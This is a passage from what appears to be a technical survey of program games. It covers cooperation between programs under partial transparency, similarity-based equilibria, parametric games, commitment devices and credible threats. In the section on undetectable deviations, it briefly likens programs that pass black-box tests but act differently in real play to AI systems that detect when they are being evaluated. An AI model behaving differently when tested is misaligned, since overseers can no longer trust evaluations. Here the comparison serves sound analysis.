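They also leave open exactly which payoffs simulationist programs can sustain without shared randomness. One idea is to run each program several times in each early round, up to a fixed limit, and once in each later round. They conjecture what this would achieve. Another idea is to change how the programs draw their rounds. The paper's example is a game between a government that may turn into a dictatorship and 99 citizens who may evade taxes. To deter rare tax evasion, the government's program must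 reach late rounds more often than the citizens' programs do. To deter a dictatorship, all 99 citizens' programs must detect it together, so they usually have to be in a later round than the government's program.

No fixed probability of stopping after each round meets both demands, even if the probability differs between players. Other schedules can, such as one that puts the government in round 1 with probability 0.8 and each citizen in round 2 with probability 0.99. Cooper and colleagues show that their negative result doesn't exclude such an equilibrium, but they don't construct programs that reach it.

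The negative result is much weaker for two players. It doesn't exclude any outcome that gives both players more than their punishment levels, as long as every alternative, including a small change in both players' strategies, would leave at least one of them worse off. It is still unknown whether simulationist programs can sustain all of these outcomes.

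## Programs that see only part of their opponent

A program that simulates its opponent must be able to run the opponent's program on any input, though it doesn't have to read the program's text. Outsiders often have less access. A company may be able to send only a few queries to a competitor's software, or may know only that both products come from the same supplier. Duclaux and colleagues model such cases by changing the input that each program receives.

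### Transparency maps

Let Σ be the finite set of programs that the players may submit. Instead of the opponent's text, each program now receives a belief, which is a probability distribution over Σ. The rules of the game include a transparency map for each player. If player 2 submits p₂, player 1's program receives the belief τ₁(p₂), and if player 1 submits p₁, player 2's program receives τ₂(p₁). Player i's payoff is

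uᵢ(p₁(τ₁(p₂)), p₂(τ₂(p₁))).

A pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different program from Σ.

If τ₁(p₂) puts probability 1 on p₂, player 1's program receives the exact identity of its opponent, as in the usual program game. If the maps give the same belief whatever the opponent submits, each program plays one fixed action, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an action and the game reduces to the base game.

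Constant programs ignore their input, so the maps don't affect them. Two constant programs are in equilibrium exactly when their actions are a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Two DefectBots are therefore in equilibrium under every map.

### Deviations that the opponent can't detect

CliqueBot deters defection because a player who switches to another program changes CliqueBot's input. The threat fails if a player can change what their program does without changing that input. Duclaux and colleagues say that player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program p in Σ, every belief μ that player 1's program might receive and every action x, there is a program q in Σ such that

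- τ₂(q) = τ₂(p), so player 2's program can't distinguish q from p, and
- q(μ) = x.

A short proof shows that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs are exactly the base game's pure Nash equilibria.

1. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are in equilibrium and play the actions a₁ and a₂. Let μ be the belief that p₁ receives, and let x be player 1's best reply to a₂.
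2. By assumption, some program q plays x on the belief μ and looks the same as p₁ to player 2's program.
3. If player 1 submits q, player 2's program receives the same belief as before and still plays a₂. Player 1 then gets u₁(x, a₂).
4. Since p₁ and p₂ are in equilibrium, this is no more than u₁(a₁, a₂), so a₁ is also a best reply to a₂. The same argument applies to player 2.
5. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the base game without randomisation is an equilibrium between constant programs.

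Mutual cooperation in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium if even one player can deviate undetectably. Suppose both programs cooperate, and player 1 can submit a program that defects but looks the same to player 2's program. Player 2's program still cooperates, so player 1 gets 4 instead of 3. Player 1 must defect in any equilibrium, and player 2 then gets 1 by submitting DefectBot and 0 by cooperating.

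The theorem can apply even when the maps reveal something about the programs. Suppose they reveal only the name of each program's maker. A program can then cooperate with one maker's programs and defect against another's. But if every maker offers both CooperateBot and DefectBot, the name gives no information about behaviour, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The name is like the beard in the green-beard effect, since a mutant can have the beard without the altruism.

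Undetectable deviations also require each group of programs that look alike to contain a different program for each action. In a two-action game, each group therefore has at least two members, so with eight programs a map can produce at most four different beliefs. Under full transparency every program looks different, so the condition fails.

Duclaux and colleagues apply the idea to black-box testing, where an observer sees only a program's answers to certain test inputs. A player can submit a program that answers the tests correctly and does something else on every other input. Testing deters this only if the program can't tell the test inputs from the input it receives in the match. Duclaux and colleagues compare the problem to AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

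### A version of DupocBot that weighs a belief

DupocBot searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, which it can't do without knowing which program the opponent is. For each program that has positive probability under its belief, the threshold version searches for a proof of at most k characters that this program, if certain of facing the threshold DupocBot, would cooperate. It cooperates if the programs for which it finds a proof have a total probability of at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call the caution parameter.

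The ordinary DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because its proof is about the opponent it faces, but the threshold version can, because it has proofs only about candidates. Suppose that Σ contains eight programs, three of which would cooperate with it, and that its belief is always uniform. The total probability of the cooperating candidates is then 3/8 against every opponent. If α is 0.2, the program cooperates with everything, including DefectBot, against which it gets 0. If α is 0.5, it defects against DefectBot but also against its own copy.

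Even a correct guess about the opponent doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate. The proof shows that the opponent cooperates when it is certain it faces the threshold DupocBot. In the match, the opponent receives its own belief, which may be vague enough to make it defect.

### A population of programs that read everything

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every map, so Duclaux and colleagues also ask which equilibria a population would reach. They use replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory. The members of a large population meet at random, and each always uses the same program. If program i has a share xᵢ of the population and an expected payoff fᵢ, its share changes at the rate

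xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄),

where f̄ is the population's average payoff. Programs that earn more than average spread, and the others shrink.

The population starts with eight programs. Four of them are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The others run their opponents in hypothetical matches:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies its action |
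| DBot | Runs the opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite action |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with CopyBot |

TitForTatBot is the tester from the LessWrong tournament. Duclaux and colleagues subtract 1 from each standard payoff, which changes neither the equilibria nor the dynamics. The payoffs below are the standard ones.

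When every program knows which program it faces, the equilibria fall into three groups. Both players always cooperate in the first group and always defect in the second. The third contains a single equilibrium, in which each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both programs then cooperate with probability 11/18, and each player's expected payoff is 2.5.

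In the fully cooperative equilibria, the players use only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot, with probabilities c, t and d. Any two of these programs cooperate with each other, so each player gets 3. Two possible deviations limit the probabilities:

- DefectBot gets 4 from CooperateBot and 1 from the other two, so it expects 1 + 3c. This is at most 3 only if c is at most 2/3.
- OBot gets 3 from CooperateBot, 4 from TitForTatBot and 1 from DupocBot. It expects at most 3 only if t is at most 2d.

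Together these imply that d is at least 1/9. DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

Duclaux and colleagues drew 1,000 starting populations at random, with every combination of shares equally likely. All of them ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot survived together in 955 cases, DupocBot and TitForTatBot in 30, DupocBot alone in 8, and DupocBot and CooperateBot in 7. DupocBot's final share was never below 0.15.

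Mutual defection doesn't last because DupocBot can invade it. A few DupocBots in a population of DefectBots earn 1 against each DefectBot, the same as DefectBots earn, and 3 against each other. Their advantage is small while they are rare, so they spread slowly at first.

An opponent designed to target DupocBot can remove this advantage. DupocTrollBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is exactly DupocBot, so DefectBot gets a payoff of 4 against it and DupocBot gets 1. After Duclaux and colleagues added this program and CupodTrollBot, 97.5 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation, and 23 of the 1,000 were still at full defection when the longest simulations ended. They then added CIMCIC and a counterpart that cooperates unless it can prove that its own defection implies the opponent's defection, which restored full cooperation in every population. CIMCIC acts as DupocBot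 does against the original eight programs, but DupocTrollBot doesn't defect against it.

Two outcomes among the eight programs, DupocBot against DBot and against EBot, depend on whether the proofs DupocBot needs are short enough for its budget, which is an open question. The results above assume they are too long. If they fit, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 are still defecting at the end.

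### A population with partial information

To vary what the programs learn, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief centred on its actual opponent. If the opponent is p, the probability of each program q is proportional to

exp(−d(p, q)/T),

where d measures how different two programs are and T is a temperature. As T approaches 0, the belief approaches certainty. As T grows, it approaches the uniform distribution. They use two measures of difference:

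- The behavioural distance is the number of the eight programs against which p and q act differently.
- The syntactic distance is the number of changes needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, divided by the size of the larger program.

Every program uses the threshold rule with the same α. With the behavioural distance and a temperature of 2, for example, the belief about DupocBot assigns probability 0.38 to DupocBot itself, 0.14 each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, and the remaining 0.20 to the other four programs. DupocBot would cooperate with DupocBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities total 0.55. It therefore cooperates with its copy if α is 0.5 but not if α is 0.6. The total is only 0.15 against DefectBot.

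The same temperature can reveal more about the opponent under one distance than under the other, so Duclaux and colleagues define a transparency level t. They draw an opponent at random from the eight programs and then draw one program from the belief about that opponent. On average, the second draw removes a fraction t of the uncertainty about the opponent, so t is 0 if the draw is uninformative and 1 if it always identifies the opponent. Of the 101 levels they tested, the following are the lowest at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

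| Caution α | Behavioural distance | Syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these levels, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below these levels, no population reached full cooperation. With α = 0.8 and the behavioural distance, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 is mutual defection, while at t = 0.48 every population cooperates. Full caution requires full transparency because, at any temperature above 0, the belief assigns some probability to DefectBot.

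Most populations below the threshold ended in mutual defection. With the behavioural distance, there were three narrow exceptions. In one, with t between 0.34 and 0.37 and α = 0.9, the shares of CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot rose and fell in cycles, and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

These thresholds depend heavily on the threshold rule. The most probable program in each belief is the actual opponent, because its distance from itself is 0 and no two different programs among the eight are at distance 0. A program that looked for the largest probability would therefore identify its opponent at any finite temperature, and could then act as it would under full transparency. The experiments measure what happens when programs act on the probabilities as given. A program that received only one random draw from the belief would lack information under any rule.

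### Does more transparency always help?

Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether a more informative map always allows every equilibrium that a less informative one does. A more informative map makes deviations easier to detect, but it also changes the inputs of the programs that were cooperating.

For a fixed set of programs, full transparency can eliminate cooperation. Let Σ contain CooperateBot, DefectBot and a program P that cooperates if its belief gives probability 1/2 each to P and CooperateBot, and otherwise defects. Suppose the map produces exactly this belief for both P and CooperateBot, and identifies DefectBot with certainty. Two copies of P then cooperate. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 1, and one who switches to CooperateBot still gets 3, so the pair is an equilibrium. Under full transparency, P's belief always gives probability 1 to the opponent's actual program,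 so P always defects, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

Adding a program that cooperates when it is certain of facing P or CooperateBot could fix this. It is harder to say whether more transparency can hurt when the players have a wide choice of programs.

The experiments show a similar pattern. If the proofs that DupocBot needs against DBot and EBot fit its budget, full cooperation at the higher caution levels is an equilibrium on some intervals of low transparency, then stops being one, and is one again at high transparency. This doesn't settle the general question, because a higher t means only that a draw removes more uncertainty on average, and the draw may still distinguish some pairs of programs less well.

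### A single number for similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each player submits a policy whose only information about its opponent is a number measuring how different the two policies are. The policy assigns a mixed strategy to each value of this number.

In the main example, each player submits a policy with a threshold θ. Each policy receives the distance between the two thresholds plus noise, which is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent for each player. It cooperates if this number is at most its own threshold and otherwise defects. If the players submit thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75, the first policy cooperates with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.5.

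If both players submit a threshold of 1, both always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 1 − Δ, where Δ is at most 1/2. Player 1 now cooperates with probability 1 − 2Δ, because the threshold is lower and the observed difference is larger. Player 2 cooperates with probability 1 − Δ, because only the difference has changed. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 gains 2Δ by cooperating less and loses 3Δ because player 2 also cooperates less, so player 1's expected payoff falls from 3 to 3 − Δ. Lowering the threshold below 1/2 reduces the payoff further, because player 1 has already stopped cooperating and player 2 cooperates even less. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help, because it only makes the policies less alike.

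Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this example has two kinds of equilibria. In one, both thresholds are at most 0 and both players always defect. In the other, both players submit the same threshold between 0 and 1. The cooperative equilibria are strict among threshold policies, unlike the equilibrium between two FairBots.

The noise needn't be small, because if it is twice as large, the players can double their thresholds and the game is the same. The shape of the noise matters more. If a player's cooperation is worth 2 to the opponent instead of 3 and the noise is normally distributed, the players must submit the same threshold in equilibrium. That threshold can't exceed the distribution's peak, so each player cooperates at most half the time.

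They also consider players who try to forge a difference of 0. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability m, and both players submit a threshold of 1. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to always defecting then expects 1 + 3m, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if m is at most 2/3. The same limit applies to ε in the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a defector with probability ε.

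#### Which payoffs the number can support

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a folk theorem holds even when each policy sees only one bit of information about the submitted policies. The bit is 0 if the players submit exactly the agreed pair of policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy plays its agreed strategy at 0 and punishes at 1. Any strategies that give both players at least what they would get if punished are therefore part of some equilibrium, provided someone designs the right rule for setting the bit. This matches Tennenholtz's result for programs that compare full texts.

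But a measure built in this way may have little to do with similarity. To support payoffs of 2 and 10/3 in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, it has to assign zero difference to two policies that cooperate at different rates, and a nonzero difference to two copies of one of those policies.

A second theorem rules this out. It covers symmetric games with additively separable payoffs, and places three conditions on the measure:

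- It treats the two players alike.
- No policy looks more similar to a given policy than that policy's own copy does.
- A player can choose any strategy and still look as different from the opponent as possible.

Under these conditions, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that cannot be replaced by another that is at least as good for both and better for one. The idea of the proof is that if payoffs were unequal, the worse-off player could do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy. Full transparency does not guarantee equal payoffs, and leaves the players to agree on one of many unequal splits.

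The assumption about payoffs is necessary. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators also play a game of Chicken, where each wants the other to give way. Similarity can lead both players to cooperate, but it doesn't determine who gives way.

#### Learning to cooperate with similar policies

Oesterheld and colleagues built a harder Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether neural networks can find these equilibria. Cooperating and defecting each mean approximating a different complicated function. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. The difference between two networks is the average distance between their outputs, plus noise.

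The networks took turns learning a best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. The average is below −5 because the networks only approximate the defecting function. A network gains nothing by cooperating with similar opponents until its opponent does the same, and an untrained network is very unlikely to do this by chance.

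In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. This training taught it to cooperate at small differences and defect at large ones. When the networks then trained against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff across all 28 runs was −2.77, and the two players' payoffs differed by 0.04 on average, in line with the theorem about equal payoffs.

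The networks cooperated almost fully before they were trained against each other and lost some of that cooperation soon afterwards. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that distinguishing a copy from a random network is easier than distinguishing a cooperative network from one that has learned to exploit others. A network that learned only the easier distinction might cooperate with opponents that are too different from it.

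### Numbers in place of code

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with lists of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. A fixed function, called the semantics, takes both players' numbers and returns each player's mixed strategy. If a player's strategy depends only on that player's own numbers, this is ordinary play, but if it also depends on the opponent's numbers, the game resembles a program game.

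When the numbers lie in a bounded range and the semantics is continuous, the game always has an equilibrium, though possibly one where the players randomise. This is an advantage over models with infinitely many programs, such as the largest-integer game, which may have no equilibrium.

In the main example, each player submits one number θᵢ between −5 and 5, and cooperates with probability

σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

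and θⱼ is the opponent's number. The coupling γ determines how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number. Suppose both numbers are 0, so both players cooperate half the time. If player 1 raises θ₁ slightly, player 1's probability of cooperating rises by some small amount h and player 2's rises by γh. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 loses h and gains 3γh. Raising θ₁ pays if γ is above 1/3.

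Todorov and colleagues derived such a threshold for all symmetric two-action games that satisfy a mild condition on the payoffs. They tested it by letting players adjust their numbers in small steps towards higher payoffs. In four games, with 100 values of γ and 20 starting points for each, the players switched from defection to cooperation near the predicted value.

The threshold describes only the direction of the first steps and doesn't show that the end point is an equilibrium. For example, in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.5, if both players have reached 5, each gets almost exactly 3. If player 1 then switches to −5, player 1 cooperates with probability σ(−2.5), about 0.08, and player 2 with probability σ(2.5), about 0.92. Player 1 now expects about 3.7. Todorov and colleagues find the same problem for a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the threshold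 is 3/7. At γ = 0.7, a player can gain about 1 by leaving the cooperative corner, but at γ = 1.5 the corner is an equilibrium.

At that coupling, a player who faces an opponent at 5 can hardly defect. Even with θ₁ = −5, player 1 cooperates with probability σ(2.5), about 0.92, because the opponent's number also raises player 1's own probability of cooperating. The model has no DefectBot, because nobody can submit a strategy that ignores the other player. Two players at −5 aren't in equilibrium, because in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma a player who switches from −5 to 5 expects about 3.7 instead of 1. The other models keep mutual defection as an equilibrium because they let players submit constant programs.

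Todorov and colleagues then use a small neural network as the semantics. Near the midpoint, the ratio of a player's sensitivity to the opponent's number to their sensitivity to their own number takes the place of γ. With a fixed ratio of 1.5, the players cooperate as before. When the players also learn the semantics, they reach cooperation if the ratio starts at 1.5, but not reliably if both sensitivities start at 0. The players can represent conditional cooperation in both cases, but small steps towards higher payoffs don't reliably lead them to it.

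### Payoffs that the code doesn't reveal

Complete access to a program doesn't reveal what its author knows but didn't write into it. Suppose two players can agree to split a prize worth 10 or fight over it, and a fight costs each of them 1. Player 2 is equally likely to be strong, with a 0.8 chance of winning a fight, or weak, with a 0.2 chance, and only player 2 knows which. A strong player 2 expects 7 from fighting, and a weak one expects 1.

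If player 1 knew player 2's strength, player 1 would offer 7 to a strong player 2 and 1 to a weak one, always avoid a fight, and keep 6 on average. But player 1's program can read only player 2's program. If it offered 7 to every program that rejected less, a weak player 2 would submit the same program as a strong one. Offering 7 to everyone leaves player 1 with 3. Offering 1 to everyone gives player 1 an average of 5, because a weak player 2 accepts and a strong one fights. So player 1 prefers the low offer, and half the time the players fight and destroy 2 of the 10.

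DiGiovanni and Clifton address this problem in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. They prove a folk theorem for games in which a player's device can disclose private information on conditions that depend on the other player's device. The conditions matter because disclosure can be dangerous. If player 2 proved their strength by showing their weapons, player 1 might learn how to defeat them. Player 2's program could avoid this danger by disclosing the evidence only to a program that will respond with an offer of 7.

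The evidence has to be something a weak player 2 can't produce, since any program can output the words "I am strong". With such evidence, player 1's program can offer 7 to a player who provides it and 1 to everyone else, and a weak player 2 gains nothing by copying a strong player's program.

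## Submitting a program as a binding commitment

A strong player 2 who discloses evidence to player 1's program benefits only if player 1 can't withdraw the offer of 7 afterwards. Program games depend on guarantees of this kind throughout, and the guarantee combines three assumptions:

- Each player takes the action that their program outputs.
- No player can replace a program after submitting it.
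- All players submit at the same time, so nobody reads another player's program before choosing their own.

Real systems may satisfy only some of these assumptions. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) studies smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can hold money. A contract can commit its owner to an action in advance, but players deploy contracts one after another, and anyone can read those already deployed.

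### Overriding the output

The fact that a computer runs the programs, Tennenholtz writes, "does not necessarily mean it is the authority to execute the selected strategies". If the players carry out the selected actions themselves, they can look at both outputs and then act as they like.

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. If both players can override their programs, both therefore defect, whichever programs they submitted. Cooperation requires both players to be bound. If only player 1 can override, player 1 always defects, and player 2 does best to submit DefectBot.

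Even weak enforcement can sustain cooperation. Defecting gains exactly 1, so a fine of more than 1 for overriding keeps two CliqueBots cooperating. Suppose instead that there is no fine, but an attempt to override works only one time in ten. Both players try to override, since there is no penalty for trying, and each ends up cooperating with probability 0.9. If both submitted CliqueBot, each gets 2.8 on average. This is still an equilibrium, because a player who submits a different text gets at most 1.

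### Replacing a program

In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) point out that a player who can't reprogram a software agent on the fly is committed to the agent's specification. Suppose player 2 is committed in this way, while player 1 may read player 2's program and replace their own before the programs run.

If both players submit CliqueBot, player 1 has no reason to change programs after reading player 2's, because player 1's program is already a best reply to it. The same is true of every program equilibrium in which the players don't randomise over programs.

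Equilibria that depend on a random choice of program fail if one player can choose a program after seeing the other's. The joint lottery, for example, is fair only if neither player sees the other's random string before choosing their own.

Player 1 also has to make any replacement before player 2's program reads player 1's. If player 1 could swap programs afterwards, player 2's CliqueBot would cooperate because it had read a CliqueBot, while player 1's new program defected. Player 1 would get 4, just as if they had overridden the output.

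Player 2 may no longer want to submit a CliqueBot, even though two CliqueBots are stable once submitted. Player 2 knows that player 1 will read its program and choose the best reply, so player 2 can ask for more than an even split.

### Submitting in turn

To see how much more, let player 1 submit first and player 2 read the program before replying. Player 1 submits this program in Tennenholtz's language:

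```
IF P1 ≠ P2 THEN DO(0, 1);
ELSE IF MY_INDEX = 1 THEN DO(0.34, 0.66);
ELSE DO(1, 0);
```

If player 2 submits the same text as player 1, player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates with probability 0.34. Player 2 then gets 3 × 0.34 = 1.02, while any other text earns at most 1. So player 2 copies the text, and player 1 gets 1 − 0.34 + 3 = 3.66.

Player 1 can bring the probability as close to 1/3 as the computer's precision allows, so the payoffs approach 11/3 and 1. Player 1 can't do better, because player 2 can always get 1 by submitting DefectBot. These payoffs are also possible when the players submit at the same time, but so are an even split and the reverse, whereas going first lets player 1 pick the split.

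Player 1 has an advantage because its program can respond to player 2's later program. If player 1 could only commit to a fixed probability of cooperating, player 2 would always defect, and player 1 could get at most 1. In economics, a Stackelberg leader is a player who commits first to a fixed strategy. The term comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of a dominant firm. A reverse Stackelberg leader commits to a rule for responding to the follower. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove that a single smart contract makes its owner a Stackelberg leader. If both players have contracts, the player who deploys first is a reverse Stackelberg leader.

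The ability to randomise matters here too. Harrenstein and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best rule for player 1 when rules can name only definite actions:

1. Take the outcome that player 1 likes best.
2. For each other action that player 2 could choose, find player 1's most damaging response.
3. If none of these actions would earn player 2 more than the outcome does, commit to the outcome and the responses. Otherwise, return to step 1 with player 1's next-best outcome.

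In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 does best by defecting while player 2 cooperates, but that gives player 2 a payoff of 0, less than the 1 it can get by defecting. Player 1's next-best outcome is mutual cooperation, which passes the test. The algorithm therefore returns "cooperate if player 2 cooperates, otherwise defect", and both players get 3. Allowing player 1's program to output probabilities raises player 1's payoff by almost 2/3 and lowers player 2's by almost 2.

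### The same changes in Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like the other to swerve.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player 1 drives straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without programs, the game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other doesn't, and a third in which each swerves half the time and expects 2. With programs, both drivers can submit the same program, which swerves if the two texts match and drives straight otherwise. They then get 3 each. If one driver switches to any other text, the other's program drives straight, so the driver who switched gets at most 1.

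If the drivers can override their programs, mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver could get 4 by going straight. But if one program outputs "straight" and the other "swerve", neither driver wants to override. The programs can therefore hold a lottery over who swerves, which gives each driver 2.5 on average. Non-binding programs help the players coordinate in Chicken, but they are useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

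If one driver can read the other's program and replace their own, mutual swerving survives, as two CliqueBots do.

If the drivers submit in turn, player 1 submits a program that always drives straight. Player 2 then gets 1 by swerving and 0 by driving straight, so player 2 swerves and player 1 gets 4. Player 1's program doesn't depend on what player 2 submits, so an unconditional commitment is enough in Chicken. This commitment is risky when the players submit at the same time, because each gets 0 if both make it.

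Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach observe that being able to deploy a contract first never hurts a player, because the player can always deploy an empty one. Harrenstein and colleagues find that committing early is not always better, but their players must commit to a complete plan. In matching pennies, for example, a player who must name heads or tails first loses every time.

### Submitting in turn with more players

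With several players, the first can turn the others against each other. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) gives an example in which several vendors offer the same item, worth 1 to a single buyer. (MEV, or maximal extractable value, is the profit available to whoever controls the order of transactions on a blockchain.) The first vendor deploys a contract that sets its price according to what the others commit to afterwards:

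- If another vendor commits to any price other than 1, the first vendor's price is 0.
- If no vendor does, and the buyer commits to buying from the first vendor and making a side payment of 1, the price is also 0.
- In every other case, the price is 1.

Another vendor gains nothing by undercutting, because the first vendor's price then falls to 0. The buyer pays the first vendor the item's full value. Without contracts, these strategies would not be an equilibrium.

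Finding the best contract becomes harder as the number of contracts grows. For games in which everyone sees all earlier moves, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast algorithm for two contracts and conjecture that the problem is NP-complete for three. They prove that it is PSPACE-hard when the number of contracts is unlimited, which is thought to make it harder than NP-complete problems.

A fixed order can also help. In *Sequential commitment games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2017) let players make voluntary, irreversible commitments at each point where they will have to choose. For two players who are never indifferent between outcomes, they find an order that always leads to a Pareto-efficient result, where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. An efficient result can still be uneven, like the payoffs of 11/3 and 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

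### Threats that players would rather not carry out

When CliqueBot punishes a defector, its player loses nothing, since defecting is the best response anyway. In Chicken, punishing can lower the punisher's own payoff. Suppose player 2 submits the program that drives straight against any unexpected text, and player 1 submits one that always drives straight. They crash and get 0 each. Player 2 would rather have swerved and got 1, but the program carries out the threat.

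The equilibrium condition only compares each player's equilibrium payoff with what that player would get by switching programs, so it ignores what a punisher loses when someone else switches. Even if each driver lost 1,000 in a crash, mutual swerving would still be a program equilibrium. Harrenstein and colleagues note that, unlike a promise, a threat that works is never carried out. But a mistake can trigger the threat: if two drivers format the same program differently, the texts don't match and both lose 1,000.

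Simultaneous submission also means that nobody has to decide whether to punish after seeing a deviation. Harrenstein and colleagues use the following game to show why this matters.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

If Row acts first and Column responds freely, Column plays left in either case, so Row plays top and both get 2. Column might threaten to answer top with right, but Row has no reason to believe it, because once Row has played top, playing right would reduce Column's own payoff from 2 to 0. Game theorists call such a threat incredible and usually discard equilibria that depend on it. But if Column can commit to the threat before Row acts, Row gets 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so Row plays bottom and Column gets 3.

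Submitting a program lets a player commit to a punishment even if carrying it out would hurt them too. The punishing program in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* lowers a deviator's payoff as much as it can, regardless of its own player's payoff. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach describe an extreme example, a smart contract that gives both players an infinitely bad outcome unless the other player makes a choice that lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the contract owner's by 1.

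One could add a credibility requirement, under which a program facing an unexpected text must play its player's best response to what the other program does. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, this would exclude nothing important, because CliqueBot already defects against unexpected texts.

The credibility requirement has more effect if players can harm each other by lowering their own payoffs. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma has a third action, sabotage, which gives the player who chooses it −1 and gives the other player 0 unless they also sabotage. The punishment level then falls from 1 to 0. A threat of sabotage can support an equilibrium with payoffs of 1/2 and 3 5/6, as the threat to loop forever did under the rule that gives both players 0. But no player would freely choose sabotage, because defecting always gives a higher payoff. The credibility requirement therefore excludes this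 equilibrium and restores the lower limit of 1.

In Chicken, the requirement would also exclude mutual swerving. Each program would have to swerve against one that always drives straight, so a driver could get 4 by switching to the program that always drives straight.

If the requirement also covered what programs do when nobody deviates, it would exclude cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player always does better by defecting against a cooperator. Only equilibria of the base game would remain, as when players can override their programs. Because players cannot override binding programs, they can use them to commit both to cooperating and to carrying out a ruinous threat.

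### Commitment devices that nobody has to use

So far every player has had to submit a program. Kalai and colleagues, whose devices respond to each other as programs do, study what commitments can achieve when players may decline to make one. A set of devices is voluntary if it contains a neutral device for every action, with two properties:

- The neutral device takes its action whatever device the other player chooses.
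- The other player's devices respond in the same way to all neutral devices, so none of them can depend on which action the player has chosen.

A player who chooses a neutral device is simply playing the base game, freely and unobserved.

In their example, two divorcing spouses face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each can hire a lawyer or act for themselves. A tough lawyer always defects. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and defects against everyone else. With the standard payoffs, the game is as follows.

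| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Cooperates in person | Defects in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Cooperates in person | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defects in person | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The flexible lawyer is a version of CliqueBot. Hiring one is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other side does, and it is a strict equilibrium for both sides to hire one.

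A conditional cooperator such as FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. But when people act privately in person, a device can't distinguish those who cooperate from those who defect, so it must either cooperate with both and risk exploitation or defect against both.

Without neutral devices, the available commitments could be chosen to favor one player. If player 1 could choose only devices that always cooperate, for example, payoffs of 0 for player 1 and 4 for player 2 would be an equilibrium. With neutral devices available, each player can secure at least the punishment level. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in two-player games, a single voluntary set of devices supports all payoffs that are feasible with correlation and give each player at least that much. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma these are the payoffs in Tennenholtz's folk theorem, so giving players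 the option not to commit rules out none of them. The set must be infinite to cover all of these payoffs exactly.

The result extends to more players if the punishers can coordinate their punishment, which they can do by a joint lottery.

Devices can also carry information. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure buried in one of three places with equal probability. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows only whether it is buried at home. They must arrive at the right place together to dig it up, and they can't talk. Without devices, their best chance is 2/3. With devices, each player can choose one of two:

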